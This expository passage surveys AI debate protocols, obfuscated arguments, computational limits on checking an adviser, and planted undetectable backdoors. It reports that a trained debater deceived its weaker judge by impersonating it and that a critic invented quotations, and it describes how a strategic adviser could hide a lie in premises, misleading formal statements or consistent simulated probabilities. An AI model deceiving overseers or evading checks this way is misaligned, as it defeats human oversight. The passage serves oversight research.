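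Some knowledge may have no written argument that the debaters could manage. In Barnes's example, a model relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked well throughout the model's training. The model could defend the rule in a debate by stating how well the rule did on each half of the training data and inviting its opponent to challenge the less accurate figure, but neither debater would remember those results. Barnes and Christiano thought experts can justifiably be 90% confident of many answers that they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. An authority that accepted only arguments the debaters could check would therefore have to ignore some of what an honest adviser knows.

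In May 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still named obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to give the right answer. A month later, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed rules that, under certain assumptions, let an honest debater win using only about as much computing power as a dishonest one.

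## Can a rival AI find the flaw in a long argument?

A rival AI can't always find the flaw, because finding it can be as hard as factoring a large number. Researchers have therefore looked for rules of debate that stop the adviser from hiding a flaw, or that let an honest critic win without finding it. Each set of rules also rejects some correct arguments.

### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the adviser to write out its whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. The critic reads all of it and names one step as wrong, and the human judge checks only that step. If the step is correct, the adviser wins. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it keeps the work manageable for both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater needs only a little more computing than it takes to go through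 the argument once, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Under this rule, the adviser could not argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factors by splitting the possible factors into ranges, because it would have to write out a division for every prime up to the number's square root, and there are more than 10^305 such primes. The honest side only has to write out a primality test, which a laptop can run in a moment.

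The rule also excludes honest advice when nobody could write out the full argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a very capable AI may reach correct conclusions in ways that leave no argument short enough for people to check. Even when a full argument exists, producing it can take a lot of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later gave the example of an AI that writes software, which would have to explain how and why every piece of its program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

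People also disagree about what counts as a good step, so the 2023 paper includes a version that allows for this. Suppose an AI reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out one study because its method was flawed. The AI has to state what share of people would agree with that decision, say three-quarters. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the AI wins if the share who agree is close to three-quarters.

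Small errors in these stated shares can add up over a long argument, so the number of ratings needed grows with K², where K measures how far the conclusion's probability can move when the probability of each judgement moves slightly. If every step matters, K can be as large as the number of steps. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. That number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, which was the point of the theorem, but it is too large for a practical debate.

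### How little the judge has to read

If judgements don't vary, the judge has very little to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits (binary digits) that a judge must look at to reach the right verdict. They treat a calculation as a network of simple logical operations, each with two inputs and one output. The adviser writes down the output of every operation, and the critic gives the number of one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, the output and the two inputs. For a calculation with s operations, this comes to

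log₂(s) + 3 bits

which is about 23 bits for a million operations and 43 for a trillion. No rules can do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit problem, the judge needs to read at least 20 bits.

This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic always finds the faulty operation. It therefore doesn't help with obfuscated arguments. It also measures how much the judge has to read, not how hard the material is to understand. At the dam, a critic can name one of the 5,000 steps in 13 bits, but the staff engineer needs an hour to judge that step.

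### Estimating instead of searching

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, doesn't require a complete written argument or a critic who can find the flaw. It works like this:

1. The adviser gives its answer, and the critic estimates the probability that the answer is right.
2. The adviser splits its answer into a few supporting claims.
3. The critic estimates the probability of each claim, and how likely the claims are to be wrong together.
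4. The adviser picks one claim and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The adviser gains points if the last estimate was wrong in the direction the adviser named, and loses points if the estimate was wrong in the other direction. The number of points is the gap between the estimate and the human verdict, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, the critic's own estimates for the supporting claims replace the verdict, so a critic whose estimates contradict one another can lose points.

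Suppose the adviser supports a false conclusion with 100 claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The critic estimates 99% for each claim. Since one of them must be false, it estimates 0% for the conclusion. The adviser picks a claim and calls 99% too low. It gains 0.01 if the claim is true and loses 0.99 if the claim is false, so its average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

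Calling the estimate too high also yields zero on average. The adviser gets a small initial reward in proportion to the critic's estimate that its answer is right, but that reward is also zero here. An adviser that knew which claim was false could gain 0.99 by pointing to it, but that would reveal the flaw. The adviser therefore gains nothing from a flaw that nobody can find, whereas under the older rules such a flaw won it the debate.

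Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any adviser, some critic can make estimates that the adviser can't distinguish from the truth, on average over many questions, without using vastly more computing than the adviser. But their procedure for building this critic needs the true answers, so nobody can run it, and developers would have to hope that training finds such a critic. The computing the critic needs also scales with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten, so the hundred claims in the example would have to come a few at a time.

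### Stable arguments

But a dishonest critic can make the same estimates, 99% for each claim and 0% for the conclusion, when all 100 claims are true. The honest adviser can pick any claim and call the estimate too low, but this gains only 0.01 because each estimate is nearly right, even though the critic is completely wrong about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for the honest adviser only if it can answer every supporting claim and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable (ρ is "rho") if, when the answer to each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. In the 100-claim argument, a 1% chance of error on each claim can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100. The stakes also rise by a factor of ρ each round, so a critic who gains from an early lie loses more when the debate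 exposes it.

The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one claim is wrong given the answers to others, and its main theorem was wrong as a result. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and they are listed as authors on the July 2026 version. The new definition limits the chance of error on each claim taken alone. The example shows the difference, because each claim is 99% likely to be true by itself, but anyone who knew that the other 99 were true would know that the last one was false.

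A false argument can't win on average, even if it is unstable. Stability matters only for getting true arguments accepted, and the protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false.

### Picking a claim at random

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published simpler rules with a stronger guarantee in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The adviser splits its claim into supporting claims and marks each one true or false. Everyone agrees beforehand how these marks determine the answer. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive, the adviser loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks one supporting claim at random, and the adviser has to split that one in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim.

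In one example, an AI has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. The AI says 66 do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers are correct and support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a false claim.

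Now suppose the AI says that 50 papers support the assumption. A single false claim would be enough to remove the majority, and the critic can rule that out only by checking all 50. The same reasoning gives the other rows of this table:

| Papers said to support the assumption | Fewest false claims if there is no majority | Chance that one random pick finds a false claim | Papers to check for a 95% chance |
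|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 48 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 14 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 10 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 5 |

To decide how often to pick each claim in a general argument, the critic gives every claim a weight. The weights must add up to at least 1 in any set of claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion. The smallest possible total of all the weights is ρ, the same ρ as in the corrected definition of stability. Li and colleagues call it the argument's fractional block sensitivity.

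The critic then picks each claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the conclusion is false, the false claims must form one of the sets that would overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1. The critic therefore picks a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 papers, each has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

The weights needn't be equal. Suppose a conclusion requires both the majority of papers and one other claim, that the data are genuine. The claim about the data can overturn the conclusion by itself, so it gets a weight of 1 and ρ rises to about 4.9. The critic picks that claim about 20% of the time and one of the 66 papers otherwise. Whichever part of the argument is false, the critic has at least a one in five chance of picking a false claim.

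Over d rounds, the chance of following false claims all the way down to the human judge is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4, 99 claims in each round and five rounds, the cost of the protocol compares with a full search as follows:

ρ^d = 4^5 = 1,024

q^d = 99^5 ≈ 9.5 billion

The critic needs about 3,070 debates, each ending in one human judgement, to have a 95% chance of catching a false answer. At a minute per judgement, this would take a person about 51 hours, compared with 18,000 years to judge every claim in the full search.

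In the new protocol, an honest adviser with a suitable argument always wins, and running the debate enough times catches a false answer on any individual question. Prover-estimator debate, by contrast, works only on average over many questions and needs a critic who has adapted to the particular adviser. The new critic has to understand how the claims support the conclusion, but doesn't need to judge which are false. The honest adviser, however, must be able to answer every claim the critic might pick.

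### Why better rules can't avoid the cost

Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules could do much better on the same tree of claims, if the only way to learn what a person would judge is to ask. A checker that is right at least 95% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false, needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d judgements. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 922. This minimum applies even if an honest critic helps the human judge and both can see the whole tree. The total includes the critic's judgements as well as the human's, so a critic who can predict the human's verdicts can make some of the judgements but can't reduce the number needed.

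However a checker spreads its questions, it will ask few about some set of claims that could overturn the conclusion. Reversing the truth of only those claims would change the correct answer, but the checker would usually see no difference.

Getting below this limit would require knowing something about the internal workings of human judgement. Mathematicians have much faster methods for checking ordinary calculations, but these use the details of each calculation. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the methods would carry over to human judgement, because they would need something like the code that produces a person's judgements.

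Removing the rival doesn't clearly avoid the problem either. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that debate assumes two equally able AI models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. It proposes having a single AI prove its answer to the judge instead. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the result would survive errors in a small share of the human judgements, or if human judgement has a particular algebraic structure. The first condition is a form of stability, and there is no obvious reason to expect human judgement to meet the second.

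### Advice that depends on every step

Li and colleagues think it is natural to reject sensitive arguments, since people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many rough judgements all being right. But such a conclusion can still be true. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, an honest adviser who reports this loses the debate.

When a conclusion needs every one of n claims to be true, ρ equals n, and the protocol is no more efficient than a full search. A lot of strategic advice has this form. A dam is safe only if its foundation, spillway and floodgates are all adequate. A network is secure only if an intruder can't get in anywhere. A plan that depends on surprise fails if one person leaks it, and a forecast that a law will pass by one vote depends on every supporter turning up. Contracts can be just as sensitive to a single error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention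 companies and governments that lost millions over misplaced commas.

Advice that pools a lot of evidence is usually more stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority would survive serious flaws in up to a sixth of all the studies. An adviser also needs only one stable argument for its conclusion, even if all the others are sensitive. An overseer could therefore reject a long chain of deductions and ask whether the same conclusion follows from several independent kinds of evidence.

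Sometimes the overseer can make a claim easier to check by changing the thing it describes. Suppose the dam needs all three of its floodgates to survive a great flood. The claim that it can release enough water then has a ρ of 3. If the authority enlarges the gates so that any two are enough, ρ falls to 1.5. The claim is now false only if at least two gates are faulty, in which case inspecting one gate at random would find a fault at least two-thirds of the time. The spare gate also makes the dam safer. The authority can't do the same for the foundation, because the dam has only one.

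The authority also has to decide what to do after rejecting an argument. If it repairs the dam whenever the adviser can't give a stable argument that the foundation is sound, the adviser gains nothing from an obfuscated argument. But it will sometimes drain the reservoir unnecessarily, because a sound foundation may have only sensitive arguments in its favour.

### Do critics help AI judges?

The newest experiments use simpler rules than these protocols and questions with known answers. They test whether a critic helps a weaker judge, but not whether the critic can defeat an obfuscated argument. By 2024, researchers had found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but results were weak or mixed when the judge could see everything.

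*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the case where the judge sees everything. One AI solved a programming problem or a grid-pattern puzzle. In some runs, it then argued alone for its answer, as the adviser at the dam does. In others, a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker AI judged whether the answer was right. The score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

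| Adviser and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not statistically significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not statistically significant) |

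In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. These critics were better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at this, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said without checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

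Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but both conditions make sense. A critic has little to add if it sees no more than the judge does, and the judge can't tell good objections from bad without checking them. An obfuscated argument makes the second condition hard to meet, because the critic may know the answer is wrong without having any particular objection for the judge to check.

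### What debaters learn when they train to win

Elasky and colleagues used the models without further training, but Kenton and colleagues trained theirs to win on maths problems, with a weaker AI as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to deceive the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

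With a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed steady as training continued. Training with an answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3%. The steadiness matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded only for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, and late in training it rarely conceded that one was right. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the first model reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. They also limited the length of critiques, which stopped the critic from winning by volume but left it less room to explain a subtle error.

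### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with people as judges, covering 507 decisions. The debates were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Accuracy didn't improve when judges heard from a single adviser, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Groups that combined weighted votes did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

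Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although that fall could have been chance. The human results are encouraging for debate, but human judges were still wrong about 40% of the time, so they would provide little protection for a town below a dam.

Debaters can also win people over by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories in which one side used tricks such as jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tricks swayed at least one AI judge, so the average may overstate their usual effect. But a strategic adviser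 could select its arguments in the same way.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Length can hide a flaw in an argument because people read slowly and miss mistakes, but it doesn't if a computer can check every step. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. If one step in five million doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof. Nobody has to search for the flaw, and it doesn't matter how sensitive the argument is.

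Writing such proofs about real software can take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years. But if an AI adviser supplies a proof, the overseer can run the checker without having to read the proof or trust the adviser.

The overseer does have to understand what the proof establishes. Suppose it shows that programs built from a certain software library can't crash with a memory error if they run as a single thread and the input is no larger than a set size. This doesn't establish that the library is secure, because the proof doesn't cover larger inputs, multiple threads or other kinds of fault.

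The formal statement can also differ from the one that people read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to check their 2023 theorem about varying human judgements, but the version they checked uses different constants and a different source of randomness from the printed one. They disclosed this and advised readers to trust the formal constants. A strategic adviser could instead choose a formal statement that resembles the claim the overseer cares about but leaves a gap, and then prove that statement correctly.

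When a problem is stated precisely, a computer can check a solution without reading most of it. The PCP theorem shows how to rewrite the solution so that checking just three of its bits, chosen at random, gives a useful test of the whole. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such methods need a mathematically precise definition of the task, and the theorem fails when steps can depend on a black box such as human judgement. Most advice depends on human judgement throughout. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair contract or a trustworthy ally, and if a proof used one, people would dispute the definition instead.

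Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in future using Lean to check mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for the rest. Suppose 4,900 of the adviser's 5,000 steps are calculations. Lean could check all of those, and the other 100 would become premises, such as the strength of a soil sample, the size of flood the dam must survive or the state of the clay. Lean can't test whether a premise is true, so the adviser would put its lie in one of the premises. The staff engineer could read all 100 premises in two and a half weeks, at an hour each, but reading a claim that the clay layer is unbroken wouldn't show whether the claim is true.

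## What do limits on computing power put beyond detection?

Lean can confirm that an argument's steps follow from its premises, but the authority also wants to know whether the premises can all be true together. An adviser often states the premises as probabilities, and checking whether a long list of probabilities is consistent can take more computing power than anyone has. Theories about hidden causes and AI models trained by someone else can be just as hard to check.

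### Probabilities that can't all be right

Suppose the authority's board has three members, Ann, Ben and Carla, who will each vote yes or no on the repair. The adviser says there is an 80% chance that the two members of any given pair will vote differently.

Any two of these figures could be right, but not all three. Either the vote is unanimous and no pair differs, or one member votes against the other two and exactly two pairs differ. So at most two pairs can differ in any vote, but the adviser's figures imply an average of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4.

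A bettor could exploit this by selling the adviser three tickets at 80 cents each, one for each pair. A ticket pays a dollar if the two members of its pair vote differently. The bettor collects $2.40 and pays out at most $2, which anyone can confirm by checking the eight possible combinations of votes.

If the adviser had said 60% each time, it could have proved that its figures were consistent by giving each member a 30% chance of being the odd one out and leaving 10% for a unanimous vote. Each pair would then differ 60% of the time. In general, probabilities for m statements are consistent if and only if there is a short certificate of their consistency, which is a list of at most m + 1 possible outcomes, with a probability for each, that produces them.

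Finding the list can be very hard. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that deciding whether a set of probabilities is consistent is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every other problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists. This belief is written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved efficiently. Deciding consistency is NP-complete even when each statement joins only two facts with "or", a case that is easy without probabilities.

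The difficulty grows because each extra fact doubles the number of possible outcomes. A computer that checked a billion outcomes a second could check every possible vote of a 30-member board in about a second. It would need more than 36 years for 60 members and almost 40 billion years for 90. Better methods are much faster on many lists, but nobody has published one that is efficient for all of them.

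Checking claims a few at a time doesn't solve the problem, because it can miss a contradiction that involves all of them. Suppose 101 members sit in a ring, and the adviser says that each neighbouring pair has a 99.5% chance of voting differently. At most 100 of the 101 pairs can differ, because votes can't alternate all the way round a ring with an odd number of seats. The adviser's figures imply that 100.495 pairs differ on average, so they contradict one another, even though any 100 of them are consistent. This contradiction is easy to see once someone points out the ring, but a tangled network of pairs may have no such simple pattern.

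Checking the bet can raise the same difficulty. Suppose the adviser gives each of several hundred pairs on the 60-member board an 80% chance of splitting, and the bettor sells a ticket for every pair. The bet is easy to write down, but to be sure of winning, the bettor has to know that no possible vote would split 80% or more of those pairs. Finding the largest number of pairs a vote can split is a hard problem called maximum cut, and an efficient way to solve it would give an efficient way to solve every problem in NP. The bettor could therefore have a bet that always wins and be unable to show that it does.

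### Theories that conflict with the evidence

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Gradwohl and Shmaya (2015), in *Tractable Falsifiability*, proposed the stricter requirement that whenever an observation contradicts the theory, there must be a short proof of the contradiction. They showed that some economic theories are falsifiable in Popper's sense but fail this requirement.

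A theory about price-fixing shows how that can happen. Suppose an adviser tells a regulator that each building firm in a region belongs to one of two secret cartels, and that firms in the same cartel never bid against each other. The regulator doesn't know which firms are in which cartel, but it has a list of every pair of firms that have bid against each other.

If the theory conflicts with the list, there is always a short certificate of the conflict, a ring of an odd number of firms in which each firm has bid against the next. Membership would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of firms.

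Now suppose the adviser says there are three cartels. Four firms that have all bid against one another would refute the theory. So would a ring of five with a sixth firm that has bid against all of them. The sixth firm's cartel couldn't include any of the five, so the ring would have to be divided between the other two cartels, and an odd ring needs at least three.

But no collection of small patterns like these covers every conflict. There are about 10^143 ways to assign 300 firms to three cartels, and each assignment might fail for a different reason. Deciding whether any assignment works is NP-complete. If every conflict had a short proof, so would every "no" answer to a problem in NP, as every "yes" answer already does. Most researchers believe that some "no" answers have no short proof, a conjecture written as NP ≠ coNP. Gradwohl and Shmaya found that the verdict on a theory can depend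 on what counts as a short proof and on which problems are assumed to be hard.

The outcome in court could depend on which side has the burden of proof. A firm trying to disprove the three-cartel theory might be right and still have nothing a judge could check. If the adviser has to prove that its theory fits, it can assign each firm to a cartel, and a clerk can check the assignments against the bidding records in an afternoon. An overseer should therefore put the burden of proof on the adviser. For example, the adviser at the dam might claim that water moves through three separate layers of rock, and that gauges in the same layer never move in opposite directions. The authority should ask which layer each gauge is in. If the answer matches the readings, then the theory fits them, but the layers still might not exist.

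### Models that pass every test in a class

An overseer can also test an adviser's probabilities against what happened. *Outcome Indistinguishability*, by Dwork, Kim and colleagues, defines what it means for a predictor to pass a whole class of such tests. The overseer compares real outcomes with outcomes simulated from the predictor's probabilities. The predictor passes if, for every test A in the class,

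| Pr[A(i, o*; p̃) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ; p̃) = 1] | ≤ ε

Here i is a case picked at random, such as one floodgate out of thousands. The real outcome is o*, which is 1 if the gate leaked and 0 if it didn't. The predictor, p̃, gives each gate a probability of leaking, and õ is a simulated outcome that equals 1 with that probability. A test takes the case and an outcome as input, sometimes with access to the predictor, and outputs 1 or 0. Pr means "the probability that", and ε is the largest difference between real and simulated outcomes that the overseer will tolerate.

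Suppose each gate has a valve from one of two makers and a seal from one of the same two, and all four combinations are equally common. A gate leaks if its valve and seal come from different makers, and stays dry if they match. An adviser who knows this says every gate has a 50% chance of leaking. The true probability for each gate is either 0% or 100%, so the adviser is always off by 50 percentage points.

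A test that uses only the valve's maker can't detect the error. Half the gates with each make of valve leak, as the adviser's figures imply, so the difference is zero. The same is true of a test that uses only the seal. But a test that uses both can output 1 whenever a mismatched gate leaks or a matched one stays dry. It outputs 1 for every real outcome and for only half the simulated ones, a difference of 0.5.

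That difference equals the adviser's average error. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) explain in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that the largest difference across a class of tests never exceeds the predictor's average error, and equals it if the class contains every possible test. So a predictor that passed every possible test would have to be close to the truth. But a real overseer can run only tests that take a reasonable amount of computing. If no efficient computation could separate the leaky gates from the dry ones, "50% for every gate" would pass every efficient test while being as wrong as before.

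Hu and colleagues also describe tests that ignore half the cases, so a predictor can give any probabilities for that half and still pass perfectly. The authority's tests have a similar gap, because they need real outcomes and so can't cover claims that haven't resolved. Where outcomes exist, Hu and colleagues suggest choosing tests for the mistakes that matter most. For example, a self-driving car that misjudges the road only 1% of the time could be making all of its mistakes on serious obstructions.

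### How access to the predictor changes the guarantee

Dwork and colleagues proved that there is always a predictor that passes the tests, however complicated the real world is. The size it needs to be depends on what the tests can access. In the table, s is the number of elementary operations in the largest test, q is the number of times a test may query the predictor, d is the number of bits that describe a case, and c stands for constants that differ from row to row.

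| What the tests can see | Size of predictor that is always enough |
|---|---|
| Cases and outcomes | c × s/ε² |
| The predictions for those cases as well | c × s/ε² |
| The prediction for any case they ask about | s × q^(c/ε²) |
| The predictor's program code | d^(2^(c/ε²)), for tests up to a fixed power of the size of the case and the code |

With ε = 0.1 and constants of 1, a predictor a hundred times the size of the tests would be enough for the first two rows. In the third row, allowing each test ten questions would raise the factor to 10^100. These sizes are upper limits, and a much smaller predictor may be enough. However, Dwork and colleagues proved that for some worlds the predictor in the third row must use a lot of computation, assuming that a certain counting problem is hard.

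The proof lets a test use the predictor's answers to easier questions to check its answers to harder ones. For example, suppose an adviser says how many groups of four people in a large network all know one another. The overseer then asks, for each person, how many such groups of three there are among that person's acquaintances. Adding up the answers counts each group of four once for each member, so the total should be four times the adviser's figure. The overseer can check the answers about groups of three in the same way by asking about pairs, and can count the pairs directly.

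At each step, the overseer only adds up answers. A predictor that keeps passing must be getting the hard counts right most of the time, so it can't need much less computation than a method that actually counts. The proof also has to correct occasional wrong answers, because a predictor can pass on average despite some errors. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction software should at least be able to query it on cases they choose. Auditors who see only past predictions can run only much weaker tests.

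This is the most useful positive result for an overseer in this line of work, because it shows that questioning can sometimes force correct answers from a more capable adviser. But the method needs a series of related questions leading down to one the overseer can check alone, and nobody has such a series linking gauge readings to the state of a foundation.

### Building an unfalsifiable model

*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an efficient way to build models that pass large classes of tests. The method makes a forecast each round, sees the outcome and adjusts. Like the charlatan's tallies, it works whatever the outcomes are, even if an opponent chooses them. It can handle outcomes with many parts and infinite classes of tests, while earlier methods handled only yes-or-no outcomes or had to go through the tests one by one. The time per forecast grows only slowly as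 the record gets longer.

One example is forecasting daily rainfall in all 50 US states. The method assigns a probability to each possible pattern of rainfall across the country. In the long run, its forecasts match the actual average in each state and how rainfall in one state varies with rainfall in another. They also match in tests that relate rainfall to temperature, season or any other measurement on a chosen list, as long as the relation is a weighted sum.

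Each day's forecast contains only 51 possible weather patterns, and no meteorologist would believe that those are the only possibilities for tomorrow. The tests don't detect this because they check only averages and how pairs of states vary together. Farina and Perdomo say that their method doesn't guarantee a model close to the truth.

The guarantee also takes time to become strong. With all measurements scaled to a maximum of 1, the average difference that a test of one state's rainfall can find after T days is at most

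4 × √(3/T)

That is 0.07 after 10,000 days but 0.63 after 120, and it takes 480,000 days to fall to 0.01. The method may do much better in practice, but the theorem guarantees little for ten years of monthly forecasts for the dam, which is only 120 forecasts.

The goal in both papers is good prediction. When the real process is too complicated to figure out, a model that cannot be distinguished from reality by any test is often the best available. Farina and Perdomo also note that such models can be useful to people with many different goals, because a model that passes the right tests has low loss on many measures at once.

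Using these results to deceive someone would take a further step, because the theorems, like the charlatan's strategy, guarantee only that some false model will pass, not that it will favour the liar. A liar can still use a coarse model to withhold what it knows, as the adviser did with the gates. The authority would then replace sound gates or leave leaky ones in place.

### Hidden behaviour in a trained model

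The adviser may be an AI model that another company trained. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that whoever trains a model can give it a hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find. The model answers as an honestly trained one would, except on inputs prepared by someone who knows a secret. An overseer who doesn't know the secret can ask as many questions as time allows and still have almost no chance of finding even one input on which the two models differ.

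The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature lets anyone confirm who sent a message, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. In theory, secure signatures exist exactly when there are one-way functions, which are calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some simple ways of training a model, an overseer can't find the hidden behaviour even by examining the whole model. One of these results assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. An example is finding the shortest distance between points when the description of the grid is unhelpful.

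This limit is stronger than the ones on consistency, because asking more questions doesn't help at all. But it involves a deliberate act by the trainer, and doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such behaviour. The dam adviser's lie is also different, because the adviser tells it to anyone who asks about the foundation.

### What the limits leave open

If P ≠ NP, no method can efficiently solve every version of an NP-complete problem, but many versions are easy. Engineers routinely solve ones with hundreds of thousands of variables, because real problems tend to have structure that software can exploit. The overseer also chooses the questions, so it can ask for probabilities in groups of three or four, as the most informative forecasting checks did, and examine every possible outcome in each group. It would miss a contradiction spread over 101 claims, but an adviser who is merely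 confused will probably produce smaller ones too.

The limits apply to liars as well. An adviser who invents three cartels still has to fit them to the real bidding records, and it faces the NP-complete problem itself if the regulator asks who the members are. Having no answer would look suspicious, although an honest adviser might also be unable to name the members if it had only learned from one informant that there were three cartels.

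Probabilities are much easier for a liar to keep consistent. The adviser can run its edited model of the dam a thousand times, keep the simulated histories, and answer every question with the share of them in which the event happens. Its answers will then all be consistent, and the list of histories is the short certificate that the authority would ask for. The adviser never has to solve the hard problem, which arises only for someone who starts with the answers and works backwards. The method is imprecise for rare events, since a flood with a one in 100,000 chance would probably appear in none of the histories. Even so, an overseer can't count on the difficulty of checking consistency to catch an adviser that works from a single model.

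An overseer can use its own AI models to look for structure that people would miss and for short certificates that people can confirm. Without a certificate, the overseer has to trust the AI that did the checking. The models also can't solve a problem efficiently if no efficient method exists.

Looking inside the adviser may help in ways that questioning doesn't. The theorems about behaviour that stays undetectable under full inspection cover particular training methods, not the large language models now in use, though nobody has proved that such behaviour can't be hidden in those models too. The overseer could also train the model or watch its training closely, which would leave less opportunity to plant a hidden behaviour. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that, for some kinds of task, an overseer can remove the effects of a planted behaviour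 without detecting it. These tasks have a regular mathematical structure that most advice lacks.

### Which assumptions still stand

Nearly every result about what efficient computation can't do rests on an unproved assumption, and one of the best-known assumptions was disproved in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all hold together when each joins three facts, or their opposites, with "or". It said that the time needed for n facts grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI disproved it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, and Anthropic followed with its own proof.

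The new algorithm is not efficient, and P versus NP remains open. Lance Fortnow, who co-invented the factoring test for forecasters, explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm brings nothing new for some other problems in NP, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many extra facts. It also doesn't speed up anything on a real computer. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

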